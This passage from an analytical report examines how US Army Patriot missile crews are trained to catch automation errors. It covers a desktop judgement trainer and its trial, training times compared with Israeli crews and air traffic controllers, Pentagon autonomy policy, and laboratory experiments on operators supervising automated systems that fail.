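The researchers therefore asked 26 people at the school, mostly warrant officers and senior enlisted soldiers, for situations that force a crew to think. They settled on nine, which they called decision-triggering events. Two are about equipment: judging whether a damaged system can still fight, and deciding what to reload or repair first. Five are about recognising and ranking attackers, among them cruise missiles, swarms, massed aircraft and mixed salvoes of missiles. In another, the crew receives an order to engage a track,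 perhaps while friendly and enemy tracks are merging. Only one deals directly with automation error, and it requires the crew to clear up a wrong classification, such as an aircraft or ballistic missile moving too slowly for its label.

That proportion may reflect how experienced crews see the danger. Graves and colleagues wrote that a friendly-fire loss "pales in comparison" with letting through a missile that carries a weapon of mass destruction, though they acknowledged that recent American combat included no case of a crew letting a hostile weapon through.

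### How the software teaches and scores

Much of what Patriot can do is classified, so the trainer does not simulate it. The scenarios take place in an invented war in the south-eastern United States, in which a hostile neighbour has seized a province of an American ally. The enemy has widely exported Cold War weapons described in public sources. The trainee sees a series of still pictures of the radar display instead of a moving one. An operator at a real console has to use several switches and tabs to gather data on a track, but the trainer shows the data on one page, under headings that soldiers already know from Army planning: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops and equipment, and time. The headings serve as a checklist for noticing missing information.

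The trainer has five modules, one at "crawl" level, one at "walk" and three at "run". The early modules give feedback after each decision, with a recorded explanation of the experts' reasoning. In the later ones, the trainee makes several decisions before getting any feedback, and a poor choice leads towards a catastrophe, after which the trainee may reconsider.

Ill-defined problems have no agreed answer, so the software compares the trainee's answers with those of three warrant officers and a staff sergeant, who discussed each problem until they reached a consensus. If the panel ranks three of five possible actions, the software gives each omitted action a 4, subtracts the panel's number from the trainee's for every action, squares the differences and adds them up. A perfect match scores 0, and the worst possible answer in the researchers' worked example scores 26. A total below 20 per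 cent of the worst possible score counts as "similar" to the experts, and one at 50 per cent or more counts as "dissimilar". Trainees also choose the facts that influenced them, which the software scores separately, but it does not score speed.

Oddly, the scoring can penalize the right actions in the wrong order more heavily than a wrong action. In the same example, a trainee who picks all three of the panel's actions but swaps the first and third scores 8, which is worse than the 2 scored by a trainee who gets the first two right and adds an action the panel rejected. There is a case for this, since doing the right things in the wrong order can kill people. A deeper difficulty is that the score measures agreement with four people. It may pass on any blind spot they share along with their judgement, and a trainee who thinks of something better gets a worse score.

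### A ballistic missile with an anomaly

The crawl module opens with a track, number 089, that is labelled a ballistic missile but has something anomalous about it. The air-defence warning is white, meaning that an attack is unlikely. The weapons status is "hold", so the battery may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. The system reports no faults. The label matters because, as Graves and colleagues note, Army units engage ballistic missiles based on their classification, without the separate identification that an aircraft gets.

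The trainee chooses among several actions, and in the trial the 20 soldiers could pick more than one. Fourteen put the track on engagement hold, 14 reported it and its anomaly, and nine asked the battalion's control centre to verify it. Four waited to see whether the track would change, and one set a class of ballistic missiles for automatic engagement. Fifteen gave the track's data as a reason, and 12 gave the white warning.

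Next, an unknown track, number 097, appears, and 18 of the soldiers asked the control centre about it. Then three unidentified aircraft appear and the warning rises to yellow. Almost everyone again asked for verification and waited. When asked to identify the aircraft, nine soldiers chose reconnaissance drones and eight chose drones sent to attack air defences, while nobody chose the option that it was impossible to tell. Twelve gave the lack of transponder replies as one of their reasons, the same kind of evidence that misled the crew who shot down the Tornado in 2003.

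Track 089 is the closest of the 15 scored problems to an automation error. It lets trainees practice a useful response, which is to hold, report and ask someone with other sources. Most of the other problems involve attackers, and the difficulty is in predicting what they will do and dealing with them in the right order. Trainees also have unlimited time to think about track 089, whereas a short-range ballistic missile arrives in about 160 seconds.

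### Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg

Twenty soldiers from the 108th Air Defense Artillery Brigade at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, tried the software. Sixteen were enlisted fire-control operators and four were warrant officers. Thirteen served as tactical control assistants, who support the officer making a crew's firing decisions. Lieutenants usually hold that officer's post, but none took part. Eleven of the soldiers had been in their current job for six months or less, and nine had certified no higher than Table VIII, the intermediate level required for a real mission. They worked through all five modules in one session, which took two hours and 13 minutes on average.

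| Module | Average time | Average score | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 34 minutes | 76% | 38% and 100% |
| Walk | 36 minutes | 64% | 29% and 100% |
| Run, scenario 1 | 23 minutes | 53% | 22% and 78% |
| Run, scenario 2 | 28 minutes | 42% | 0% and 79% |
| Run, scenario 3 | 12 minutes | 48% | 0% and 93% |

The last average is probably too high. It is based on a maximum of 15 points, but the module's three problems are worth 7, 6 and 6, a total of 19. Out of 19, the soldiers averaged about 39 per cent, so the scores did not recover at the end. The soldiers also spent much less time on the final module, perhaps because they were tired. The scores mainly show that the problems got harder. Nobody took tests of equal difficulty before and after the training, so the scores cannot show whether anyone learned from it.

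The evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' ratings of their own skill, on a scale from 0 (no experience) to 7 (able to train others). Eighteen soldiers gave usable ratings.

| Area | Before | After | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting work and task priorities | 3.94 | 4.89 | Yes |
| Reviewing and changing priorities | 3.94 | 4.67 | Yes |
| Setting engagement priorities | 4.28 | 5.06 | Yes |
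| Anticipating the intent of a track or formation | 4.44 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Anticipating the launch of air-to-surface or anti-radiation missiles | 4.78 | 5.33 | Yes |
| Anticipating that a track will split | 4.72 | 5.22 | Yes |
| Anticipating jamming | 4.56 | 5.06 | No |
| Anticipating a need to change the system's settings | 4.00 | 4.56 | No |
| Anticipating the sequence of an attack | 4.28 | 4.83 | No |
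| Countering a wrong classification | 3.72 | 4.33 | No |
| Countering a coordinated attack on the battery | 3.00 | 3.50 | No |

Six of the 11 areas rose significantly, meaning that a change of that size would seldom arise by chance. The most relevant area for a supervisor of automation, countering a wrong classification, narrowly missed significance with a probability of 0.05. Its average gain was larger than the significant gain for track splits, so the difference between the six significant results and the other five is small. The six are also less certain than they appear, because 11 comparisons can be expected to produce an occasional false positive. A strict correction for this would require a probability below about 0.005, and the lowest in the study was 0.009, so none of the six would pass.

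The soldiers gave both ratings on the same form after the training. This makes sense because people often discover only during a course how little they knew. But it also encourages them to report progress, because trainees who have just spent two hours on training would like it to have helped.

Graves and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They wanted a larger sample from several units, and they say they cannot tell whether the soldiers' decisions in real operations improved. They had no comparison group, so the trial cannot show whether two hours of extra procedural drill would have done as much. They ran no later test, although they describe these skills as perishable. They also did not give the soldiers a false label on a Patriot simulator after the training, so the trial leaves open whether the software helps a crew catch an automation error.

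The soldiers mostly liked the trainer. Eighteen of the 20 found the scenarios realistic and 15 would recommend the software to all Patriot crews, though only 11 agreed that it had prepared them to do the tasks as part of a crew. Some disputed the panel's answers or explained that their own battery's procedures called for something else. Two were visibly frustrated at losing marks for giving a low priority to a swarm of attack drones. The researchers thought that an instructor could turn such disputes into useful discussion. They had watched two warrant officers work through a module together and argue about the experts' reasons, and the two may have learned more from this than from their score.

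The trial also produced conflicting evidence about ordinary training. The researchers had seen little practice in judgement, yet 16 of the 20 soldiers said they had already been trained in methods of solving engagement problems. The brigade may have put unusual emphasis on this, or the soldiers may have interpreted the question broadly. Only six said their training always required them to analyse information to counter a wrong classification, and three said it never did.

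The researchers meant the software to supplement procedural training, and its users must already be able to read a Patriot display. The researchers gave copies to the school, the certification team, the brigade and the command that oversees Patriot units, and demonstrated the software at the Pentagon in May 2017.

### What crews thought they needed

Two years later, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) tried to list the skills that Patriot crews use in supervisory control. For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, they interviewed 29 crew members, trainers and evaluators. Each interviewee sorted cards naming eight known problems, most drawn from research on automation, by how much each could harm a mission. The most harmful problem scored 8 and the least harmful 1.

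An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked highest, with an average of 6.9, followed by failure to take in and combine critical information (5.6) and a poor grasp of one's own role in the battle (5.1). Automation bias ranked second from last, at 3.0, just above the strain of doing two jobs at once.

The low rank for automation bias is hard to interpret. Most of the soldiers said the Army had so heavily stressed the consequences of trusting the machine that they would not simply go along with it. They may have learned the lesson of 2003. But people prone to automation bias do not usually notice it in themselves. The warrant officers, who tend to know the system best, also ranked it higher than other soldiers did, though the groups were too small to compare statistically. The more experienced interviewees said bias can come from ignorance as well as laziness, since an operator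 who does not know how a fault affects the display has no reason to question what it shows.

Most interviewees were similarly unworried about identifying tracks, as long as crews followed the established procedures, which require more than one person to confirm an identification. This is a fair argument for drill, but it assumes that the people confirming a track have independent evidence. The crew that shot down the Tornado also followed its procedure.

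From the interviews and earlier research, Drzymala and colleagues listed six skills: crew resource management, decision-making, interpretation, situation awareness, system operation and vigilance. The Army taught and tested system operation mainly as a procedure for changing settings. Soldiers said they had learned how the system works largely by studying it themselves, particularly on deployment, when they had time and access to the equipment. Some said that evaluators observed situation awareness directly, while others said that evaluators could only infer it. Vigilance is the hardest skill to teach at home, because crews seldom sit through long watches until they deploy, when a shift may last 12 to 24 hours.

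The researchers proposed seven changes. One was a standard set of measures of the skills, because evaluators mostly recorded outcomes such as whether a crew destroyed the missile or spared the friendly aircraft. Another was to teach operators the system's limitations and why it behaves as it does, which they thought would help more than additional procedural training. They did not test this, and the ranking behind it reflects opinions about what goes wrong rather than evidence of what prevents it. The desktop trainer could supply only part of this teaching. It lets soldiers practice doubting a suspicious track, but its designers deliberately left out details needed to understand why Patriot's software would mislabel one.

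## Training time: US Patriot, Israeli Patriot and air traffic control

Teaching crews why Patriot mislabels a track would take time, and in 2006 the US Army allowed little of it. A new officer could be making firing decisions about eight months after starting to learn the system. That year, Hawley and colleagues compared similar jobs elsewhere and found that an Israeli Patriot officer needed at least 31 months to reach the same post, and an American air traffic controller needed 28 to 40 months to work alone. They noted that both organisations prepared trainees for more than three times as long as the US Army did, but did not claim that either had the right answer.

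### Three routes to the console

The American figures came from conversations with people who knew the training, and their estimates varied. An officer spent about four months on Patriot in the basic officers' course and then as little as four months learning in a unit before qualifying as a tactical control officer, who makes the crew's firing decisions. An enlisted operator took a 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance. After another four months in a unit, or about nine months in total, the operator could qualify as a tactical control assistant.

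Hawley and Mares used one Patriot battalion's gunnery tables as their example. That battalion gave soldiers 90 days from arrival to finish the basic tables, 180 to reach Table VIII (the entry-level certificate for a crew) and 270 to reach Table XII, the highest. Other units may have set different limits. Including about four months of school, a soldier who just met the deadlines reached Table VIII about ten months after starting on Patriot and Table XII after about 13. Trainees did all their unit training in a working battalion, where, as Hawley and Mares note, people's time is usually overcommitted.

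The Israeli route was longer because it took future officers through the assistant's job first. The table gives the shortest time for each stage.

| Stage | Months | Running total | What the trainee did |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operator course | 4 | 4 | Qualified as a junior tactical control assistant |
| Junior assistant | 4 (up to 12) | 8 | Watched in the engagement control station under supervision and did other battery duties |
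| Senior assistant course | 2 | 10 | Then served as a squad leader |
| Two officers' courses | 7 | 17 | Attended only if selected from the best sergeants |
| Junior tactical control officer | 12 | 29 | Trained heavily on simulators, with no place on a crew that answered real alerts |
| Air-defence tactics course | 2 | 31 | Could then serve during alerts, in a crew of three officers |

The total is 31 months only if the trainee spends the minimum time as a junior assistant and goes straight from squad leader to officer training. A full year as a junior assistant would make it 39 months. Unlike the American operators' course, Israeli training for both jobs covered only the air battle. Certified operators took periodic practical examinations, and anyone who failed one came off alert duty automatically.

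The two armies differ mostly in how they prepare the officer. An Israeli soldier could become a senior assistant after ten months, compared with about nine for an American assistant. But the American officer in charge might have spent eight months on the system, while the Israeli officer had worked as an assistant and then spent a year as an officer whom nobody relied on in a real alert. An officer who has done the assistant's job knows from experience what the assistant's reports leave out, and that knowledge is probably worth more to a supervisor than the extra months alone.

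The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US civil aviation regulator, trains en-route air traffic controllers, who direct aircraft between airports. Candidates first passed tests of aptitude and trainability. They then spent four months at the FAA's academy in Oklahoma City, working largely on simulators, with about two instructors for each student. The instructors were retired controllers, and one coached the student in real time while the other checked particular skills. Trainees then served an apprenticeship at the centre where they would work, which lasted two to three years depending on how complex the centre's airspace was. To certify, a trainee had to perform well enough and persuade a mentor that they were ready to direct traffic alone.

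A controller who moved to another centre had to start the apprenticeship again, though an experienced one might finish it faster. The FAA's rule implies that much of a controller's skill is knowing what normal traffic looks like in one place, and so what is odd there. When a Patriot crew deploys overseas, its airspace, its likely enemy and the friendly traffic around it all change at once, but the battalion's deadlines include no equivalent of a new apprenticeship.

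Hawley and colleagues call the controller's job conceptually similar to the Patriot operator's, but the resemblance is partial. An apprentice controller handles real aircraft on every shift and soon sees whether an instruction worked, while a Patriot operator on a quiet watch gets little such feedback. An hour in an air traffic centre is therefore likely to teach more than an hour on a Patriot watch, so the Army could train its operators for as long as the FAA trains controllers and still give them much less practice.

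Selection also complicates the comparison. The FAA tested its candidates and the Israelis promoted their best sergeants, so good performance by either group might be due as much to who was selected as to how long they trained. Hawley and colleagues compare training times but not results, such as how many errors Israeli and American crews caught. Their figures therefore show that other organisations thought long preparation was worthwhile, but not how much it improved performance.

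### Where 5,000 hours comes from

The laboratory's researchers used a figure from the psychologist Donald Norman to judge whether eight or nine months was enough. In a 1993 book, he wrote that turning a novice into an entry-level expert in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. Hawley and colleagues do not say how Norman arrived at this figure. They also cite the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Neil Charness, who a year later put the transition from novice to expert at 10,000 hours. Hawley and colleagues attribute the difference to how an expert is defined. That is fair, but a figure that doubles with the definition cannot be used to decide whether training is long enough.

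The laboratory's two reports also differ on what the 5,000 hours cover. Norman described three phases of learning: gathering facts, turning them into skill through practice, and then reorganising what one knows into a better picture of the whole. The 2006 report gives 5,000 hours for the middle phase, but the 2007 report gives the same figure for all three. The last phase, which Norman thought came more from reflection and study than from practice, is the closest to adaptive expertise. If the 2006 report is right, a crew could complete its 5,000 hours and still have the last phase ahead of it.

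Another reason not to treat hours as a threshold is that, as Ericsson and Charness argued, experience does not produce skill automatically. They argued that skill depends on deliberate practice, in which a learner works for a long time to improve particular skills under a coach who gives frequent feedback. By that standard, a shift spent watching a quiet display adds almost nothing to skill. Hawley and Mares point out that the 5,000 hours are cumulative and include school and all other relevant preparation, so some trainees start with some of those hours already completed. Experienced air defenders can also convert faster, as the short Patriot courses for Ukrainian crews showed.

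Even so, the American programme fell far short of Norman's figure of 5,000 hours. For a soldier who works 40 hours a week with no leave, the 270 days to Table XII contain about 38.5 weeks, or 1,540 working hours, under a third of that figure. The 19-week operators' course adds 760 hours and brings the total to about 2,300, or 46 per cent. If only the air-battle part of the course counts, the total is at most about 1,920. These estimates favour the Army, because they assume that a soldier in a unit does nothing but practise air battles.

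The same calculation raises a problem for the laboratory's argument. At 40 hours a week, 5,000 hours take 125 weeks, or about 29 months. Two years is enough only for someone who works 48 hours every week. The Israeli officer's 31 months come to about 5,400 hours if every working hour counted as practice, but some of those hours went to other battery duties. Hawley and colleagues say that both longer routes are consistent with the research on expertise. Both routes match that research in calendar time but probably fall well short of it in hours of coached practice.

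Reaching 5,000 hours in a simulator would take far longer than any of these programmes. The crews whom Graves and colleagues watched certifying for deployment fought for at most three hours a day. At that rate, 5,000 hours would take more than six years of working days, or more than three if every hour of battle came with an hour of useful review. If people become competent Patriot supervisors in two or three years, they need fewer than 5,000 hours of simulated combat. What a crew does in its hours therefore deserves more attention than the total. Crews may learn more from ten battles that each contain a plausible false label, with a coach who explains each one, than from 100 battles without them.

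### What a longer apprenticeship costs

Longer training leaves an army with fewer certified people, because soldiers leave their jobs on a fixed schedule. Suppose an officer spends 36 months in a Patriot unit. About 27 months of certified service remain if certification takes 270 days, but only five if it takes 31 months.

Training time increases the number of officers a unit needs by more than it might seem. Suppose, for illustration, that a unit must always have six certified tactical control officers. If officers arrive at a steady rate and nobody fails or leaves early, the number of officers the unit needs is six times the length of a posting in months, divided by the number of those months for which each officer is certified.

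| Time an officer stays | Time to certify | Certified months | Officers needed to keep six certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 270 days | 27 | About 8 |
| 36 months | 31 months | 5 | About 43 |
| 60 months | 31 months | 29 | About 12 |
| 120 months | 31 months | 89 | About 8 |

The second row looks absurd, and it overstates the burden in two ways. First, the 270 days begin after school, whereas the 31 months include about 15 months of courses. If officers took those courses before the posting began, they would need only 16 months in the unit, and about 11 officers would be enough. Second, the trainees would be useful. In the Israeli system, the future officer had been a junior assistant and a squad leader, posts that somebody has to fill anyway. The calculation assumes that trainees can do such work, but this holds only while there are enough junior posts, and no battery could find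 them for 37 spare officers.

The last row shows that if officers stayed at the console for ten years, the Israeli route would need about as many of them as the American programme needs with three-year postings. Long training is expensive mainly because the Army moves people on soon after it has trained them. This supports the laboratory's proposal of a warrant-officer career for missile operators. One Army researcher passed on hearsay to the laboratory's team that flying instructors demand more of warrant officer students, who will stay pilots, than of commissioned ones. For such a career to work, the Army would have to keep capable people in one job, and pay and promote them well enough that they wanted to stay.

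A longer apprenticeship would also make units appear less ready, because certificates count towards their reported readiness. A battalion that held its soldiers back for two years would report fewer ready crews, even though the soldiers were no less able. Hawley and colleagues therefore wanted the Army to change how it counted qualified crews, but were not certain that its personnel system could cope. They also wanted trainees to advance when they were competent instead of when the course ended. This makes sense for learning, but units would not know in advance exactly when replacements would arrive.

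Instructors are harder to find than training time. Coaching one crew over 270 days would occupy an expert for most of that period, and that expert would otherwise be serving in a crew. The FAA partly avoided this problem by hiring retired controllers. The Army could do the same with retired warrant officers, but Patriot's software changes often enough for a retired operator's knowledge to become outdated.

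The FAA noticed that trainees who had observed in a centre before their formal training progressed faster and dropped out less. An Army unit could likewise seat new soldiers as observers in the back of an engagement control station at little cost. However, the trainees who sought out observation time may simply have been keener, and Hawley and colleagues do not say whether the FAA checked for this.

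Deployments add to the strain. The Government Accountability Office described heavy overseas commitments, which leave few soldiers free to serve as apprentices and few experts free to teach them. Operators do have time to study the system on deployment, but if a crew learns to question the computer there, it does so after the Army has already given it live missiles.

In 2017 Hawley still blamed routine personnel practices for moving operators to new posts too soon. He noted that nuclear submarine crews and air traffic controllers had protected their standards by building subcultures that often put them at odds with their parent organisations. Patriot units had not done so, and they seem unlikely to while an officer's next promotion depends on leaving.

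### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) provides that training, doctrine and procedures "applicable to the system in question will be established". It makes the under secretary for personnel and readiness responsible for training policy, and the armed services responsible for developing and carrying out the training. These clauses do not set a number of training hours or require a test of whether an operator can detect an automation error, so the services decide both.

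The training supports a broader requirement that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Scharre (2023), who helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, noted that this wording was unchanged from the earlier version. The directive comes closest to requiring adaptive expertise in its principles for artificial intelligence, which say that relevant personnel must have "an appropriate understanding" of the technology. It is unclear whether that principle applies to the older software in a Patriot battery.

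These provisions date from January 2023 and may not last. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) reports that a June 2026 memorandum from President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. That deadline fell in early September 2026. The memorandum also calls for a curriculum to teach national security staff what AI can and cannot do, which is much more general than training for a particular console.

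Demand for supervisors may soon grow. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says that targeting doctrine the Pentagon revised in April 2026 envisages systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the doctrine is put into practice, many more people will supervise automated systems as Patriot operators do, and the services will have to decide how many months of training to give them.

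The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the services field them. It exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, and Patriot and Aegis appear to fit that description in their defensive role. The exemption makes sense only if the operator can stop a wrong shot. Hawley wrote, after 35 years with Patriot, that an automated system in the hands of an inadequately trained crew is in effect a fully automated one. If he is right, a weapon can qualify as supervised even if its operator has never learned to tell when the computer is wrong.

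## Control-room experiments: teaching rules, theory or failures

None of the Patriot inquiries or trials compared crews trained in different ways, so they cannot show which kind of training makes an operator better at catching the computer's mistakes. Psychologists have run such comparisons with simulated industrial plants. Operators in refineries and nuclear power stations supervise automated systems, as Patriot crews do. The simulations run on desktop computers, and researchers can teach students to operate one in an afternoon and can make it fail on purpose.

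Several of these experiments distinguish practised faults, which trainees dealt with during training, from new faults, which they did not. As one would expect, the results lean towards drill helping with practised faults and an understanding of the system helping with new ones, but the pattern is not clear-cut.

### A control panel with and without an explanation

In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, Kieras and Bovair (1983) used a panel of switches, buttons and lights, which was much simpler than a plant. Forty people learned to make one of the lights flash. Half of them first learned that the panel was supposed to be the firing control for the ray guns of the starship in Star Trek. A diagram showed power passing through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could feed the guns, and this group had to pass a quiz on it before continuing. The other half,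 the rote group, got no explanation. Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for a panel in working order and eight for malfunctions, and repeated each one until they had done it correctly three times in a row.

The group with the diagram learned a procedure in 194 seconds on average, and the rote group in 270. Over three tests, the last of them a week later, the diagram group used a correct procedure 80 per cent of the time and the rote group 67 per cent. Understanding did not slow the diagram group down, as they took about 17 seconds to carry out a procedure as taught and the rote group took 20. Kieras and Bovair had deliberately made some of the procedures longer than necessary. After a week, the diagram group used a shorter version in 48 per cent of the cases where one existed, and the rote group in 16 per cent. Hatano and Inagaki proposed the ability to change a procedure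 as one sign of understanding.

The diagram group spent about 19 minutes learning the explanation and then needed about 13 fewer minutes of practice on the procedures, so they trained about six minutes longer than the rote group. Kieras and Bovair did not give the rote group six more minutes of practice, which might have closed part of the gap between the groups.

The explanation did not always help. On seven of the ten procedures, the two groups' learning times did not differ significantly. In one malfunction, the guns had failed. The light for the main accumulator was on, which meant that the accumulator was sound, so the right response was to report the fault without trying the other accumulator. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. A week after training, only two of the 18 people in the diagram group and four of the 19 in the rote group handled this malfunction correctly. Participants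 had apparently reduced the malfunction procedures to one rule, which was to try the other accumulator before giving up. The diagram group could have worked out from the diagram that the rule was wrong here, but most of them did not.

The diagram group also concluded much more often than the rote group, without ever pressing the firing button, that the panel could not work. They made this error about 49 times, compared with 15 for the rote group, although the rote group made far more errors in total. An operator with a theory of the machine can reason to a wrong conclusion and see no need to test it.

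All eight of those malfunctions were practised faults. To see how people handled new ones, Kieras and Bovair gave the panel to ten students without teaching them any procedures. Five had studied the diagram and five had not, and all had to work out for themselves how to make the light flash, thinking aloud as they did so. The five with the diagram needed an average of nine actions to deal with each malfunction at first, and the others needed 23. By their third round of the same malfunctions, the others needed about eight, matching the diagram group. Understanding the panel therefore helped mainly while the malfunctions were new. The groups were very small, but the difference was large. The students without the diagram caught up by trial and error, which is not a way a weapons crew can learn.

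Kieras and Bovair thought the diagram helped because people could infer the steps from it. Nearly everyone can use a telephone without knowing how the network works, because that knowledge would not tell them which buttons to press. In *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras concluded that a system's overall function and the principles behind it are not important to someone learning to operate it. He was writing about a simple device, but his claim can help trainers decide what to teach. A Patriot operator would probably gain little from a lecture on radar physics. Learning how the computer uses a missing transponder reply would help more, because the operator could infer from this how much an unanswered query proves.

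### Procedures against system knowledge

A panel that does nothing until someone touches it leaves out most of a supervisor's work. Later researchers used the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS), a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support equipment. Automatic controllers keep the cabin's oxygen, carbon dioxide, pressure, temperature and humidity within set limits. The operator watches these five quantities, takes over by hand when one drifts out of its limits, runs tests to find the faulty part and orders its repair. The operator also has minor duties, such as clicking on a symbol as soon as it appears. CAMS follows invented rules, so knowing about real spacecraft gives a student little advantage.

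Hockey, Sauer and Wastell (2007), in *Adaptability of Training in Simulated Process Control*, gave two groups six hours of training on CAMS. One group's training emphasised how the system works, and the other's emphasised procedures. Both groups then ran the cabin for three hours with a mix of familiar and unfamiliar faults, and with noise during the middle hour. The system-trained group did better at the main task of controlling the cabin, especially when faults were unfamiliar or complex. The procedure-trained group did better at lower-priority tasks that needed deliberate control of attention, and the noise disrupted that group less.

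Because both groups trained for the same time, this is a fairer comparison than the one with the Star Trek panel. Catching a strange misclassification seems closer to the main task in CAMS, where operators trained to understand the system did better. But a weapons crew also has many secondary duties, such as passing reports and answering calls, and the crew of the Vincennes had to do them during a gun battle. Operators trained to understand the system may neglect these duties when it is noisy. Hockey and colleagues suggested that training for safety-critical work should develop skill in using both procedures and knowledge of the system.

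### Drill against attention training

In 2010, Burkolter, Kluge and colleagues tested drill itself in *Comparative study of three training methods for enhancing process control performance*. They recruited 48 aeronautics and engineering students near Zurich, of whom 40 finished, and randomly assigned them to three kinds of training on CAMS. Each kind lasted about three and a quarter hours, including breaks, and covered the same five faults, such as a leak in an oxygen valve.

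The 13 students in the drill group spent three minutes reading about a fault and memorising the steps for dealing with it, then practised on that fault five times. Another 13 had emphasis shift training, which is meant to teach people to divide their attention. The whole simulation ran, but they practised only one of the two main jobs at a time, either keeping the cabin within its limits or finding the fault. The remaining 14 did the same exercises and also trained in situation awareness, which means perceiving what is present, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. In the later exercises, their instructor froze the simulation and asked, for example, what the temperature was doing, what that meant and what they needed to do now. The instructor then discussed their answers. These last two groups met each fault only three times.

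All 40 students ran the cabin for 45 minutes on three occasions: straight after training, two weeks later and six weeks later. They did not practise between sessions, and they did not know which faults would occur or when. The table shows the percentage of wrong diagnoses.

| Faults and time of test | Drill | Emphasis shift | Emphasis shift and situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, straight after training | 22% | 40% | 50% |
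| Practised, two weeks later | 51% | 59% | 57% |
| Practised, six weeks later | 33% | 41% | 52% |
| New, straight after training | 46% | 39% | 54% |
| New, two weeks later | 51% | 51% | 52% |
| New, six weeks later | 46% | 39% | 36% |

The drill group did best on practised faults in every session, and it also found them faster. Straight after training, it took 223 seconds on average, compared with 292 for the group with combined training. On new faults the two groups took about as long as each other, 301 seconds for the drill group and 298 for the combined group.

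Burkolter and colleagues concluded that drill helped with familiar faults and that the combined training helped with new ones. Their figures support the first conclusion much better than the second. Averaged over the three sessions, the drill group misdiagnosed 48 per cent of the new faults and the combined group 47 per cent. The combined group looks good on new faults mainly because it did so poorly on practised ones, misdiagnosing 53 per cent. After six weeks it led by about ten points on new faults, but with 13 or 14 people in each group and very uneven scores, this could easily be chance. The overall pattern was statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level for speed, but only at the 10 per cent level for accuracy. The researchers accepted the looser level to avoid missing a real effect in a small sample.

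In this experiment, drill clearly improved performance on practised faults and barely reduced it on new ones. But the improvement was limited to the five faults the drill group had rehearsed, and it faded. Two weeks after training, the group got half the practised faults wrong and did no better on them than on new ones. Its accuracy recovered somewhat by the sixth week. Some of these changes may be unrelated to memory, because the two later sessions used partly different faults, some of which may have been harder.

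Burkolter and colleagues also report an earlier experiment that compared drill with two other methods, one of them error training. Drill was the most effective of the three for diagnosing familiar faults, even 9 and 13 weeks after training. It does not seem to discourage people, since the Zurich students who drilled reported more effort than the others (69 on a scale of 100, against 48 and 51) but were no less motivated afterwards.

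The situation-awareness training did not measurably raise situation awareness. When the researchers froze the simulation during the later tests and asked what the cabin was doing, the three groups' answers did not differ significantly. Everyone scored low, so the questions may have been too hard to show a difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that such training raises awareness, or that higher awareness makes people better at finding faults. Burkolter and colleagues suspected that the students were overloaded, because the emphasis shift exercises taught them rules and the freeze questions then asked them to reason about the system before they had learned those rules well. They suggested that trainers could delay the attention and awareness training until students had thoroughly drilled the basic procedures. Hawley's team had proposed a similar plan for Patriot crews, but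 the experiment did not test it.

Every student had a manual during the tests that described the symptoms of 16 faults and the steps for repairing them. The manual presumably covered the eight test faults that the students had not practised, so these faults were new to the students but already understood by somebody else. Many possible errors in a weapon's software would be new in this sense, and a good manual and briefing could help with them. The Zurich results provide little evidence about errors that no engineer has discovered.

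### Training with an aid that fails

In the CAMS experiments described so far, part of the plant broke and the displays showed the effects, whereas a Patriot crew has to deal with a computer that misinterprets what its sensors pick up. Researchers in Berlin came closer to this by adding an automated aid to CAMS that sounds an alarm when a fault occurs, names the fault and lists the steps for managing it. The aid can fail to report a fault or give a wrong diagnosis. An operator who relies on the aid and misses an unannounced fault makes an omission error. One who follows a wrong recommendation makes a commission error, as did the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, draw the same distinction between missing and incorrect advice.

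In a 2008 conference paper, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people trained with a diagnostic aid that sometimes fails learn to catch its failures. They recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one. In a four-hour first session, all of the students learned to find and manage faults without the aid. In a second session they learned to use it, and the researchers warned them all that it might fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid then missed two of the ten training faults for half of the students, and the experimenter made sure they knew it, while for the other half it was right every time.

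The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid diagnosed 11 correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The researchers recorded every reading the students called up, since the simulation showed most data only when someone clicked on it.

| What the researchers measured | Trained with missed alarms | Only warned |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute while the aid was silent | 19.1 | 14.4 |
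| Failed to notice the first fault without an alarm | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second fault without an alarm | 18% | 22% |
| Share of relevant readings checked after a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Students who had experienced the aid missing faults in training were much less likely to miss unreported faults later. This took no extra time, because both groups trained for three units of 20 minutes and the aid failed twice for one of them. A warning alone achieved little. Of the students who had received only a warning, 80 per cent missed the first fault that the aid failed to report. This is a reason to be cautious about the claims of soldiers who told Drzymala and colleagues that the Army's warnings had made them wary of the machine. Once the warned students had missed one fault, they did almost as well as the others.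 A single real failure therefore taught them about as much as the training had taught the first group, but in a weapons crew that failure could be a shootdown.

None of this helped when the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Students who had seen the aid miss faults were no more careful about its diagnoses, and about three-quarters of each group ordered the wrong repair. All the students had spent hours finding faults by hand. Hawley's team had wondered whether operators of automated weapons should learn on less automated equipment first, and the result suggests that such training would not be enough on its own.

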